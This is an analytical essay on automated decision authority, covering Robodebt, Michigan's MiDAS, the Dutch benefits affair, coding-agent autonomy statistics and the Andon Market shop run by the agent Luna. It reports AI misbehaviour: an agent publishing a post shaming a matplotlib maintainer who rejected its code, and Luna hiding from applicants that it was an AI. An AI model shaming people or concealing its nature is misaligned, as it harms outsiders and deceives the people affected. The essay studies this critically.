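The scheme was part of a package meant to save A$1.5 billion over five years, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*. Repayments and compensation instead reached A$2.4 billion, Reuters (2025) reported. That total includes A$475 million in additional compensation, which the Federal Court approved in June 2026. Payments to people who choose an individual assessment of their losses should start in mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. That is about 12 years after the first automated letters.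 The royal commission found that the scheme had contributed to suicides.

### Fraud findings in Michigan

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) issued fraud findings as well as demands for money. It began deciding fraud cases for the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency in October 2013 and also searched six years of earlier claims. The state later acknowledged that nobody had double-checked its findings and that the agency had automatically imposed large fines and penalties, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants*.

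Michigan accused about 40,000 people of benefit fraud, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* reports that the state confirmed that more than 20,000 of about 50,000 fraud findings were false. The error rate was 93% for findings that software made and no person reviewed.

The agency's later review suggests that some human involvement helped, though not nearly enough. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency was reviewing about 28,000 cases from 2013 to 2015 and had reversed 47.5% of those reviewed that year. Staff had probably played some part in these 28,000 cases, because subtracting them from the 50,000 leaves about 22,000, and 93% of 22,000 is just over 20,000,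 which matches the state's count of false findings. If so, staff involvement roughly halved the error rate, but nearly half of the accusations were still wrong.

A person whose fraud finding is reversed may still have been overpaid, because an honest mistake can cause an overpayment. Software can find a discrepancy by comparing records, but other evidence is needed to show that someone meant to deceive.

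In February 2016, state auditors found that only 8% of appeals had upheld the fraud finding, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so this figure alone could have exaggerated the problem. But the 92% of findings that failed on appeal is close to the state's 93% error rate for unreviewed findings. In April, the auditors found that the agency had not properly notified accused people in 2014, so they could not appeal in time. A low number of appeals would therefore have been weak evidence that the findings were right.

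Claimants sued Michigan in 2015, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement in October 2022. A court gave final approval in January 2024. Only people whose wages or other assets the state had seized on or after 9 March 2015 were eligible. The lawyers' list had about 8,100 names, roughly a fifth of the people accused of fraud. The agency separately announced $20.8 million in refunds. Michigan Building Trades reported that the state's House Democrats said the refunds would not fully compensate families, because some had lost their homes or gone bankrupt.

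### The Dutch affair was less automated

The Dutch tax authority also ran the country's childcare benefits. From 2013, it made greater use of software to select suspicious applications before payment. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020) describes a self-learning model that used examples of correct and incorrect applications and several dozen indicators, including whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found the model discriminatory for at least the period from March 2016 to October 2018.

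Staff then checked the selected applications by hand, so the model had no authority to refuse a benefit. Officials also stopped payments to whole groups of parents who used a childcare organisation under suspicion, sometimes before investigating any individual parent. They assumed that about 80% of the parents in such a group were in the wrong. The parliamentary inquiry found no quantitative basis for this assumption.

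Much of the harm came from the tax authority's "all or nothing" rule. Suppose a parent received €10,000 for childcare and had to contribute €1,000 herself, but paid only €800. She had to repay the full €10,000, which she had already spent on childcare. Officials at the tax authority proposed in 2014 that parents in this position repay only the missing contribution, here €200. A missing signature could also lead to full repayment. Poorer parents received larger benefits, so they faced larger demands.

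Officials could also decide that a parent had acted with malice or gross negligence and refuse her a personal repayment plan. She then had to pay in 24 equal instalments, or €417 a month in this example, and could lose her car or home if she couldn't pay. According to internal memoranda from 2019, the authority had rejected around two thirds of requests for personal plans on these grounds, often without a second assessor.

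The Dutch cabinet rejected a hardship clause when it designed the benefits law, essentially because the authority had so many benefits to pay that it needed to operate like a machine. An official who has to apply a rule without exceptions offers little more protection than software would. The highest administrative court also upheld the strict approach until October 2019, so parents who appealed usually could not get the penalty reduced.

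Officials in the social affairs ministry warned in August 2013 that full repayment was very severe for parents who did not know the rules. In August 2017, the national ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families, but ministers regarded their treatment as an isolated case that had been resolved. They recognised the wider problem only in 2019, when an advisory committee found institutional bias and the government ended the full-repayment rule.

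The tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents (DutchNews.nl, *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives*, 2024). Social workers removed more than 1,600 children from affected families, though the benefit demands may not have caused every removal. The whole government resigned in January 2021, after a pledge of at least €30,000 for each family (DutchNews.nl, 2021). Three years later, many parents were still waiting for effective compensation (DutchNews.nl, *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress*, 2024).

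### Savings targets, ready data and volume

These cases fit the claim that software first gets authority over the people least able to object, but other explanations also fit. Robodebt depended on easy data matching, but that does not explain why it started when it did. The department had been matching earnings with tax data since 2004, and had stored the results since 2010–11, without letting software issue the debts.

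Volume is a stronger explanation. The matching produced about 300,000 possible discrepancies a year, and staff could investigate only about 20,000. With automation, the department expected to handle 783,000 in 2016–17, including older ones, or 39 times as many. But volume does not explain why the department also stopped getting payslips from employers or dropped the rule that averaging was a last resort, changes that reduced the cost of each case by relying on weaker evidence.

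Savings targets help to explain both the Australian and Dutch cases. Australia approved Robodebt as a budget measure. The Dutch tax authority received €25 million for extra checks and had to recoup that amount every year by reducing incorrect awards. Its benefits directorate worked on this basis until 2019. An agency with such a target can appear to succeed by refusing money to people who are entitled to it.

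In the cost model, this makes r negative, because the agency gains from an error that nobody contests. The average debt in the Robodebt pilot was A$2,546. Suppose everyone who does not contest a wrong debt pays it, and a successful complaint costs the agency the repayment plus A$500 in staff time. Wrong debts then bring in money overall unless people contest at least 84% of them. Below that rate, checking each debt first would lower the agency's income even if the checks were free.

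A savings target gives the agency a reason to raise doubtful debts. Those debts produce savings only if most people pay, which is more likely when people have little power to object. The scheme eventually cost A$2.4 billion, but that cost came years after the officials who designed it had counted the savings.

One feature of Robodebt is evidence against the claim that agencies automate first where objections are weakest. The department planned to have staff help people with recorded vulnerabilities, such as homelessness or psychiatric illness, and people who needed interpreters or lived in remote areas. If weak objections were the only consideration, it would have automated these people's cases first. The protection was unreliable because staff applied the vulnerability markers inconsistently and the markers often lapsed. Many of the people who got automated letters had left the benefits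 system, and some had full-time jobs. Their main difficulty was that they no longer had the evidence they needed.

Taxpayers are a useful comparison group for welfare recipients because many are better off and the government holds the same data about them. Tax offices also process ordinary returns by computer, so automation alone does not distinguish the two groups. But annual income is the right basis for an annual tax, whereas Robodebt used it to infer what someone had earned in a particular fortnight. This difference could explain why automated tax assessment causes fewer false debts, regardless of taxpayers' power to object.

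The treatment of old debts supports the claim more clearly. In 2016, a budget savings law removed an effective six-year limit on court action to recover Australian social security debts. The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended restoring it, and saw no reason to put benefit recipients on "any different footing from other debtors". The change left welfare recipients with weaker protection than other debtors just as the department was using software to look for their old debts.

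### Letting software approve but not refuse

A benefits agency can save staff time without letting software refuse anyone. Suppose it receives 100,000 applications and the software confirms that 80,000 meet every condition. The agency pays those at once and sends the other 20,000 to staff, so a person examines every case before it is refused. If each case takes half an hour, staff spend 10,000 hours instead of 50,000.

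An agency that considers only its own costs would automate refusals and have staff check approvals, for the same reason that the call centre has staff check refunds but lets software refuse them. An agency's choice to automate approvals or refusals is therefore better evidence of its priorities than how much it automates.

Automatic approval also has risks. In its early years, the Dutch system paid benefits first and sometimes checked them up to five years later. A Bulgarian gang used false addresses to collect housing and healthcare benefits. Public anger after the media exposed this in 2013 encouraged the harsh treatment of parents. Honest claimants can also suffer, because a mistaken approval may later become a debt for money they have spent. Staff would need to examine demands for repayment as well as initial refusals. Robodebt, MiDAS and the Dutch affair mainly harmed people from whom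 an agency tried to recover money.

### Benefit agencies in 2026

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing an AI model that picks Universal Credit claims for review. The department says in IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) that staff will make all the decisions. That puts decisions about payments at level 2. But if nobody approves the selection, the model has authority over who faces a review, which can be stressful even for someone who keeps her benefit. The Dutch model also only selected cases, so claimants' protection depends on what staff do next. Publishing how often staff find nothing wrong, broken down by claimant group, would show whether the model is picking the right people.

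South Africa introduced its Social Relief of Distress grant in 2020 with an automated system that vets applicants. An economic think tank and a campaign group challenged the system in the High Court, which found it unconstitutional and invalid, legal scholar Mark Gaffley writes in *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (Wits University, 2026). The government has appealed. The case shows how organisations can object on behalf of applicants who could not easily sue alone.

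New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development is increasingly using automated decisions to notify people of benefit changes, according to the Public Service Association's *Rushed law changes, and automated decision-making on top of job cuts* (2026). The association, a union with an interest in protecting its members' jobs, warns that job cuts will leave too few staff to monitor the software. In its main example, people processing a rushed law change wrongly suspended payments, which is better evidence of the effects of understaffing than of software errors.

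Australia's Department of Social Services has made one of the clearer commitments to limit AI. Its AI statement rules out uses that involve direct contact with the public or significantly affect individuals, and requires a person to check every output, according to APS AI Tracker's *Department of Social Services*. Staff use AI for work such as summarising documents. But these commitments may not cover a system like Robodebt, a fixed formula that an agency could run today without calling it AI. They also come from the department that sets policy, not from Services Australia, the separate agency that runs the payments.

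The royal commission recommended a legal framework for all automated government decisions, whatever the technology. People would have a clear route to review, agencies would explain their systems in plain language, and independent experts could examine the rules and algorithms. The commission also proposed a body to audit such systems. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reported that the government said in 2023 it would consider both the framework and the audit body. An April 2026 opinion article in The New Daily said that nothing had changed.

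A right to review may not lead to a human decision. According to The New Daily, people who challenge the results of some newer Australian assessment systems can go to a reviewer in the department or at the tribunal. But the reviewer can only order another assessment, which the system also decides. If that is right, these systems are at level 5, since the reviewer can examine the case but can't change the result. The same gap could arise in the European Union, because Article 22 of the GDPR leaves benefit claimants' safeguards largely to the law that authorises the automation.

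## Coding agents: autonomy granted by the people who bear the errors

Software developers were the first people to use AI agents on a large scale. They have far more power over those agents than a benefit claimant has over the program that raises her debt, because they can stop an agent in the middle of a task, undo its work or switch to a competitor's product. If software always gained autonomy first where people were least able to object, developers would have been among the last to grant it.

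A coding agent is an AI model that can read and edit files and run commands. Given a bug report, it finds the relevant code, changes it, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. The developer can then submit the result as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that a colleague can review before merging them into the shared code. Deployment puts the merged code into the product customers use.

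### What nearly a million tool calls show

Much of the evidence comes from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and sells access to them. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls made by its customers' agents. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending a message. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, and no other field made up more than a few per cent.

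Claude itself read each call in context and rated its risk from 1 (a mistake would have no consequences) to 10 (a mistake could cause substantial harm). It also rated autonomy from 1 to 10, with low scores for agents that followed explicit instructions and high scores for agents that worked independently. The researchers then grouped similar actions and averaged the scores in each group.

| Action | Average risk | Average autonomy |
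|---|---|---|
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Deploying fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |

The researchers set no fixed criteria for each score, so the numbers are more useful for comparing actions than for judging any one of them. Anthropic could not tell whether the cryptocurrency trades went through, but their low risk score looks odd if the money was real. Anthropic also believes many of the riskiest actions, such as stealing data, were security tests.

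A person appeared to be involved in 73% of the calls, which leaves about 270,000 with no sign of one. Only 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. One difficulty is that the text of a call may include a message from someone whose post the agent is moderating, and that person has no control over the decision. The true share of calls with human involvement is therefore probably below 73%, although some customers may review their agents' work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

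The sample counts actions rather than tasks, so it gives extra weight to tasks that take many actions, such as programming. If an average coding task took 50 tool calls and an average task elsewhere took five, software engineering could account for half of all calls but only one task in eleven. An agent that refuses a refund in a single call would hardly show up in the sample.

The data also come from one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026, and other companies' agents may follow a different pattern. They do not cover older software. Australia's Robodebt program was issuing debt notices in 2016, long before coding agents existed, so programming came first only among agents built on language models.

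### Less approval, more interruption

By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user to approve each action. New users let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people who have used it for about 750 sessions do so in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic divides the agent's work into turns, each lasting from when Claude starts working until it stops. Users with around ten sessions of experience interrupt about 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupt about 9%. If interruptions were independent, the chance of at least one in a ten-turn session would rise from 40% to 61%.

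Anthropic attributes this to users moving from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the two rates describe experienced users as a group, so some of the extra interruptions could come from people who still approve actions by hand. Interruptions are also an imperfect measure of how many mistakes users catch. Of 500,000 sampled interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% happened because the user had enough help to carry on alone. The Decoder, a technology news site, read the same data less favourably and concluded that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

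Users who approve each step may not be checking much either. They approve 93% of the actions for which agents ask permission, according to *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber. Careful users could approve that many if nearly all the requests were harmless, but so could users who click "yes" without reading. Telling the two apart would require knowing what share of the harmful requests users refused.

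The agent also stops on its own. Anthropic found that Claude Code asks over twice as many clarifying questions on the hardest tasks as on the simplest ones, and that on hard tasks it stops to ask more often than users interrupt it. About 35% of its stops offer the user a choice between approaches, and 11% ask for approval before an action. These stops give the user a chance to correct the agent, but only if the agent recognises when it is unsure.

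Most turns are short, with a median of about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. The growth was steady across model releases, so Anthropic thinks that trust, harder tasks and product improvements also contributed. It argues that models can already handle more autonomy than people give them. The Decoder notes that Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI make similar arguments. All three companies sell AI and would benefit if customers delegated more.

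Anthropic later analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, using data up to April 2026. By then, users spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. The company wanted to learn whether people without formal coding experience could direct an agent through complex technical work. If they can, fewer of the people directing agents will be able to spot a mistake by reading the code.

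### Shorter leads in other fields

Agents in other fields seem to have had less freedom. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed 306 people who build agents, focused on 86 systems that organisations were already using or piloting, and interviewed 20 teams. Finance, technology and corporate services were the most common fields.

In 68% of the deployed systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and in 47% it took fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed used workflows that people had largely laid out in advance. For example, one agent that helped clinicians get insurance approval always checked coverage, then medical need, then risks. It did each part alone but could not change the order or the goal.

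Many respondents came through the researchers' professional networks, and the step counts come from only 60 systems. The study ended in November 2025, so current agents may run for longer. It still helps explain why teams limited their agents. Teams often released an agent to their own employees first, because mistakes there did less damage and experts were on hand to correct them. Agents that dealt with customers had tighter limits, including mandatory human approval at critical steps.

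This counts against the claim under test if employees can object more easily than customers, though in many firms the reverse may be true. The teams themselves gave a simpler reason: mistakes in front of customers cost more. The cost model represents this as a higher r, the loss an operator bears whether or not anybody complains.

### Why code came first

Programmers had ways to check and undo work long before they had agents. A compiler rejects some faulty code, and a test suite can run thousands of checks in minutes. Version control stores earlier versions, so a developer can restore a file an agent has ruined. Pan and colleagues describe coding as a rare case in which agents get such fast feedback. A team building insurance agents may learn of a mistake only when the company loses money or a patient's approval is late.

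Only one of the 20 teams let its agent explore freely, and that team used a sandbox sealed off from the live system and ran automated checks on every change. Anthropic expects trust to grow more slowly in law, medicine and finance, where checking an answer can take a lot of work.

Developers also know enough to judge much of what an agent produces. An invented example shows why they might still stop approving each step. Suppose a developer's time costs $90 an hour and approving an action takes ten seconds, or $0.25. The agent gets 2% of its actions wrong, and she notices every mistake afterwards and takes two minutes, or $3, to undo it. Without approval, mistakes cost her an average of $0.06 per action, so she saves money by letting the agent run. Approval is worth her time only if a mistake takes more than about eight minutes to fix.

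She objects to every error in this example, so the contest rate is 100%, yet she still drops the review. This suggests that the cost of an error can matter more than the chance that someone contests it. She would want to approve an email to 5,000 customers, because if a wrong one cost her company $2,000, the expected loss at the same error rate would be $40.

Developers delegate to coding agents because most mistakes do little harm. Bearing the errors does not by itself make people delegate sooner, since it gives them a reason to check more carefully. But when a developer is the only person affected, she can decide alone, without negotiating with a union, consulting a works council or giving anyone a right of appeal.

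Automatic approval gives an agent decision authority in a narrow sense, at level 3 on the scale, because its edits to the developer's files take effect unless she stops it. Defenders of the claim could fairly reply that it was always about decisions an operator imposes on other people, since Eubanks and Alston wrote about such decisions. But the claim is then narrower and barely applies to much of what AI agents do today.

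The argument depends on developers being free to choose how much autonomy to give the agent. An employer could require automatic approval and set output targets that leave no time to watch the agent, while still holding the developer responsible for its mistakes. The developer would then be in a similar position to the call-centre workers who faced discipline for following a faulty script.

### How much Google's engineers still do

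Google reported that AI wrote 75% of its new code, up from 25% in October 2024, and that developers review the AI-generated code, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*.

Google DeepMind measured human involvement more directly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found that AI was automating some parts of AI research, but that humans remained involved and research as a whole had not accelerated significantly. The Chinese technology site Huxiu gives detailed figures in *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026). By September, AI was mainly responsible for writing 91.3% of code changes, but only 11.9% of requests to merge code counted as fully autonomous. For the rest, people still set the direction, corrected the agent repeatedly or rewrote important parts.

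A request counted as fully autonomous if it took fewer than three rounds of human instruction. This measures how much help the agent got, not whether a person approved the result. One engineer might give a single instruction and then read every line before merging the code, while another might give ten and merge the result unread. The first agent has more autonomy, but the second has more authority over the people who use the product. The figures also don't show whether all the help was necessary, since engineers may step in out of habit.

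It is also getting harder to review code well before approving it. A team in Google Cloud's Office of the CTO found that reviewing and integrating code had replaced writing it as the main bottleneck. One engineer had spent days building a large feature with an agent, and the pull request was so big that no single reviewer could understand all of it. Someone who approves such a request has the authority to reject it but not the information needed to judge it, so their approval does not count as human review in the sense used here.

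By late November, DeepMind had given its agents authority over computing power that their human colleagues also need. *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026) reports that agents decide which experiments to run for the next Gemini model and manage a share of the laboratory's computing power. The laboratory has not disclosed the size of that share. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Gemini's development, called AI's contribution to building its successors a major factor in recent progress, according to The News International. If an agent wastes computing power, the laboratory loses time and money, and its researchers are well placed to complain. This is therefore another case where agents received authority early and the operator bears much of the loss from their errors.

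### When the errors reach other people

An agent's mistakes become harder to undo as its work moves away from the developer's computer.

| Where the action takes effect | Who bears a mistake | What can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own copy of the code | The developer | Restoring an earlier version |
| The shared code | Colleagues | Reversing the merge |
| A live product | Customers or claimants | Restoring the old code, but not the payments they have missed |
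| A message or public post | People who may never have used the agent | A correction, which some readers won't see |

Tests protect outsiders less well than they protect developers, because they only check that a program does what its developers expected. Robodebt's averaging could have passed such tests. If its developers had assumed that annual wages were spread evenly over the year, a test based on that assumption would have accepted Mia's false debt in the earlier example. If a coding agent wrote that program today, the deployed program would have authority over claimants even if the agent had asked its developer to approve every line.

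The developer may still need only two minutes to restore the old code, but a claimant could spend months getting her money back. Unless the agency counts that harm, automatic approval looks as safe as it did when the coding agent was editing a private file. Experienced developers can judge the risk to their own work well and still underestimate the risk to other people.

Agents can also affect outsiders directly. In February 2026, an agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used charting program, and a maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a blog post shaming him, according to the AI Frontier newsletter *Week 7, 2026* (2026). Although he had full authority over the code, the maintainer could not control the agent or switch it off. Other agents have taken unintended actions on outside websites, whose owners had not agreed to supervise them either.

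Anthropic argues that regulators should not require people to approve every action an agent takes, since this would slow the work without necessarily making it safer. It wants rules to focus instead on whether people can monitor the agent and intervene. This makes sense for a developer who can watch her own agent and stop it. The matplotlib maintainer and a benefit claimant cannot stop the agents that affect them, so their protection depends on how closely somebody else is watching. Anthropic's overall averages do not show how many of the roughly 8,000 irreversible calls had a person involved. Breaking that number down by whether the action affected the user or an outsider would show whether developers are as careful with other people's interests as with their own.

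## Andon Market: a language model as shop manager

Andon Market is a small shop in San Francisco where an AI agent called Luna manages human staff. Andon Labs, the startup behind the experiment, decided how much freedom to give Luna. The shop's employees had no say in this, unlike developers, who can decide how much freedom to give their own coding agents.

Y Combinator's company profile, *Andon Labs*, describes the company's goal as "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop", so the company has an interest in presenting Luna as independent. But its business also includes finding out how AI agents fail, and it has published details that make Luna look much less independent than the headlines suggested.

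### From free snacks to employees

The shop's forerunner was Project Vend, in which Andon Labs and Anthropic put an agent called Claudius in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's lunchroom. Anthropic found that Claudius was good at tracking down suppliers, such as sellers of a Dutch chocolate milk. But customers talked it into discounts and free items, including a tungsten cube. When one customer questioned the 25% staff discount because nearly every customer was staff, Claudius agreed with the criticism, but Anthropic reports that it did not reliably learn from such mistakes. By August 2025, agents were running seven vending machines in company offices, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). These agents set prices and chose stock, so their mistakes mostly cost the operator money.

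Luna is an AI agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude. In April 2026, Andon Labs gave it a shop with a three-year lease, $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, prices and opening hours, and manages the shop through security cameras, email and a phone line.

Luna also hired people, which gave it authority over employees for the first time. After a camera image showed an employee using a phone during a quiet hour, Luna added stricter phone rules to the staff handbook, Claw Times reports. The day after the shop opened, Luna lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask whether someone could come in.

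Luna wrote in *On Running a Real Business*, a post from 13 days after the opening, that it made dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input. To the question of whether it could fire people, it answered "technically yes". An agent's description of its own powers is weak evidence of what its operator will let it do, and the first dismissal was a better test.

### The dismissal, step by step

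Andon Labs announced the dismissal on 14 August 2026. Much of the detail below comes from TechFeed, a Japanese technology site that summarised The Decoder's article on the lab's write-up, and from The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*.

1. Six days before hiring anyone, Luna wrote a staff handbook. Three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal.
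2. One worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and once opened the shop 68 minutes late when working alone. Luna formally recorded only six of the late arrivals. It gave warnings and arranged extra training, but had lost track of the handbook and went no further.
3. Someone at Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the worker was "really the right fit".
4. Luna found the policy but proposed only a warning.
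5. The lab pointed out that the worker had already had several formal conversations and a written warning. Luna then reviewed the whole record and recommended dismissal. Besides lateness, it cited ignored instructions and misuse of the company card. It also offered an alternative, a final warning with a two-week improvement plan.
6. People at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Luna had advised that a person should tell the worker, according to Pirate Wires (2026).

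This is level 2 on the scale of decision authority, where software recommends and a person decides. People did more than that level requires by starting the review and supplying facts that Luna had missed.

Perrigo's TIME headline, *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (2026), is therefore misleading. Andon Labs fired the worker, on a recommendation it had prompted Luna to make. The lab encouraged the misreading by announcing that "an AI boss has fired a human employee", though it also wrote that it had to remind Luna to act (The Star, *A real-life Terminator*, 2026).

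The full title of the OECD's incident record, *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), also links the firing to financial losses. The shop lost nearly $40,000 in five months, but InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект вперше звільнив людину* (2026) attributes the loss to Luna's doubtful business decisions. InternetUA also notes that algorithms had already dismissed delivery workers, so the firing could be a first only for language models. If the Dutch regulator is right about Uber's account closures, Uber gave much simpler software more authority than Luna had.

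### Did the lab lead Luna to its answer?

Asking whether someone is "really the right fit" suggests an answer, and the lab asked again after Luna proposed a warning. The second prompt contained relevant facts, so Luna had a good reason to change its recommendation. But an employer who wanted to dismiss someone could keep asking leading questions until the model recommended it, then present the result as the software's neutral judgement. If a model recommends dismissal 40% of the time and its answers are independent, asking a second time whenever the first answer is milder raises the chance of a dismissal recommendation to 64%.

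Andon Labs replayed the case with seven AI models, three times each. Four models recommended dismissal every time, while GPT-5.6 Terra never did. A user on X predicted that the older GPT-4o would not fire the worker. The lab then tested that model, and it chose dismissal in 20% of runs. The lab concluded that the most advanced models would make the same decision as Luna and that weaker ones would be less likely to.

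Three runs per model are too few to say much about how the models differ. A model that recommends dismissal 70% of the time will do so in all three runs about a third of the time, and one that recommends it 30% of the time is equally likely to never recommend it in three runs. GPT-5.6 Terra's result also fits poorly with a simple link between capability and dismissal, since that model is much newer than GPT-4o.

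Critics had said GPT-4o agreed too readily with its users. If the replays included the lab's prompts and the models were only agreeing with the lab, GPT-4o should have recommended dismissal often. It did not, which suggests that the prompts alone did not determine the answer.

All the replays concerned the same worker, whose record was so bad that many human managers would have dismissed the worker. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of the lab, said a human boss would have acted much sooner. A harder test would change the facts, for example by attributing six of the late arrivals to medical treatment or by putting a colleague's late arrivals in the worker's file. That would show whether the models can detect an unfair dismissal, which matters more to employees than how often the models recommend dismissal.

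### What protected the staff

Andon Labs, not Luna, formally employs the staff, who have guaranteed pay and full legal protections. In its launch post, the company promised that "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", then added "For now", according to Fortune (2026).

Software can't be anyone's legal employer, so the shop's workers are formally employed by a company, as they would be at an ordinary chain, and that company has to follow labour law. This protects workers in some cases. Luna once approved a schedule with shifts on seven consecutive days, for which California can require extra pay, and the lab would have been liable for any breach. But employers in California can generally dismiss people for any reason that isn't illegal, or for no reason, so legal employment offers little protection against a dismissal that is merely harsh or mistaken.

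The lab's promise to intervene is also narrow. According to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*, the lab said human management steps in only if the AI makes an illegal or unethical decision. Taken literally, this policy describes level 3, where the software's decision stands unless someone stops it. The lab's handling of the dismissal was more protective than the policy.

The staff were probably protected most by being closely watched. Luna had hired only three people, and a company that studies AI failures was monitoring how it treated them. In the cost model, Andon Labs also has an unusually high r, the loss an operator bears from an error even when nobody complains. The lab sells its expertise in AI safety, so an unfair dismissal could ruin its reputation even if the worker left quietly.

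So far, Luna has mostly been too lenient to threaten anyone's job. Luna and Mona, an agent that runs a café in Stockholm for the lab, approved all 26 leave requests they received. One employee told Pirate Wires that this was the easiest job he'd ever had and called his supervisor "a damn near non-entity". InternetUA quotes another employee, Felix, as saying that the arrangement made him feel sick, but that he was there because he needed a job. Even with good legal protection, a worker in that position can't easily leave.

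### The same agent at an ordinary employer

An ordinary employer could easily make the lab's first prompt unnecessary by tracking lateness with a simple counter, which doesn't require a language model. Target, an American retail chain, dismisses staff who collect 12 points for lateness and absence, according to Burleigh's *Target is starting to track employees' unexcused lateness and absences* (2026). At the worker's rate of lateness, a counter applying Luna's handbook would have flagged the worker for a written warning after about four shifts, assuming none of the late arrivals was excused. If the counter then sent the record and the policy to an agent, the agent wouldn't have to remember either.

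The employer would still have to decide whether a person must approve each dismissal. Suppose a chain has 1,000 shops like this one and each agent recommends one dismissal a year. Reviewing each case for three hours would take 3,000 hours a year, less than two full-time jobs. The chain could easily afford this, so cost would be a weak excuse for letting agents dismiss people without human approval. Paying people to search all 1,000 agents' logs for problems the agents missed would cost much more.

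The reviewers would also need the power to change the outcome, which Andon Market's staff lacked when Luna failed. In June 2026, while Luna was offline, two visitors from a Boston hospital's digital psychiatry division tried to buy mugs. The employee in the shop could not take payment because nobody had authorised staff to do so. The visitors spent about two weeks arranging the purchase by email, The Next Web reports, and the mugs arrived broken.

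Petersson warned that developers are increasingly training models to be "more ruthless and follow goals". If he is right, Luna's leniency is a poor guide to how later agents would manage people. One staged experiment can't show how often ordinary employers would accept an agent's recommendations, or how many of those recommendations would be wrong. It does show something about this operator's priorities, since a company that wants to take people out of the loop still kept them in it for a dismissal, while leaving rotas and purchases to Luna.

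### Applicants had less protection than employees

Luna advertised the first jobs on Indeed, a job site, and held the phone interviews itself. It offered some applicants work after one call of 5 to 15 minutes. It turned down computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, because they had no retail experience. daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary of the launch post, describes the hiring decisions as independent.

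Luna did not always tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked. It said that being an AI was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing", because it would confuse candidates and put good ones off. Some applicants may therefore never have known that software had rejected them, so they would have had no reason to ask for a person to review the decision.

| Decision | What people at the lab did | Level |
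|---|---|---|
| Rotas and handbook rules | Could correct them afterwards | 4 |
| Rejecting an early applicant | Left the decision to Luna | 4 at most, and 5 in practice for anyone unaware of the AI |
| Hiring a replacement for the dismissed worker | Set a condition that blocked the hire | 2 |
| Dismissing an employee | Prompted, reviewed and carried it out | 2 |

Rejected applicants had no contract, no guaranteed pay and no colleagues who might speak up for them. The promise about livelihoods did not help them, because they had no job at the shop to lose. *From Hire to Fire*, an article in a University of Miami law review, describes how people rejected by screening software can sue for discrimination, but suing is hard for someone who doesn't know what rejected them.

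The operator thus gave the agent more authority over outsiders than over its own staff. This supports the claim under test, and the comparison is useful because the company, the shop and the agent were the same in both cases. But the employee lost an income, whereas an applicant lost a chance at one job, and an employer could reasonably take more care over dismissals for that reason alone.

While looking for a replacement, Luna favoured an applicant with several warning signs, including frequent job changes, and the models also recommended hiring the applicant in all 21 replays. After the lab reminded the models of the previous worker's problems, they recommended checking references first in 18 of the 21 replays. Luna could not reach any of the referees but still gave the applicant a paid trial shift and again recommended hiring them. The models made the same recommendation in 17 of the 21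 replays. The lab then required at least one confirmed reference, and the applicant did not get the job.

This condition protected Andon Labs from a bad hire but did not help a good applicant whom Luna had wrongly rejected. A call centre that checks refunds but not refusals has a similar incentive. The replays also tested only a candidate Luna had selected, not the people it had turned away.

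## What surveys show about who is managed by software

Surveys so far mostly show that software does not manage low-paid workers, migrants or people without a union more often than others. Case studies can't make this comparison because they show only what software can do to the workers of one company. The surveys, however, largely count tools and seldom record who makes the final decision.

### Hours, tasks and scores in the European Union

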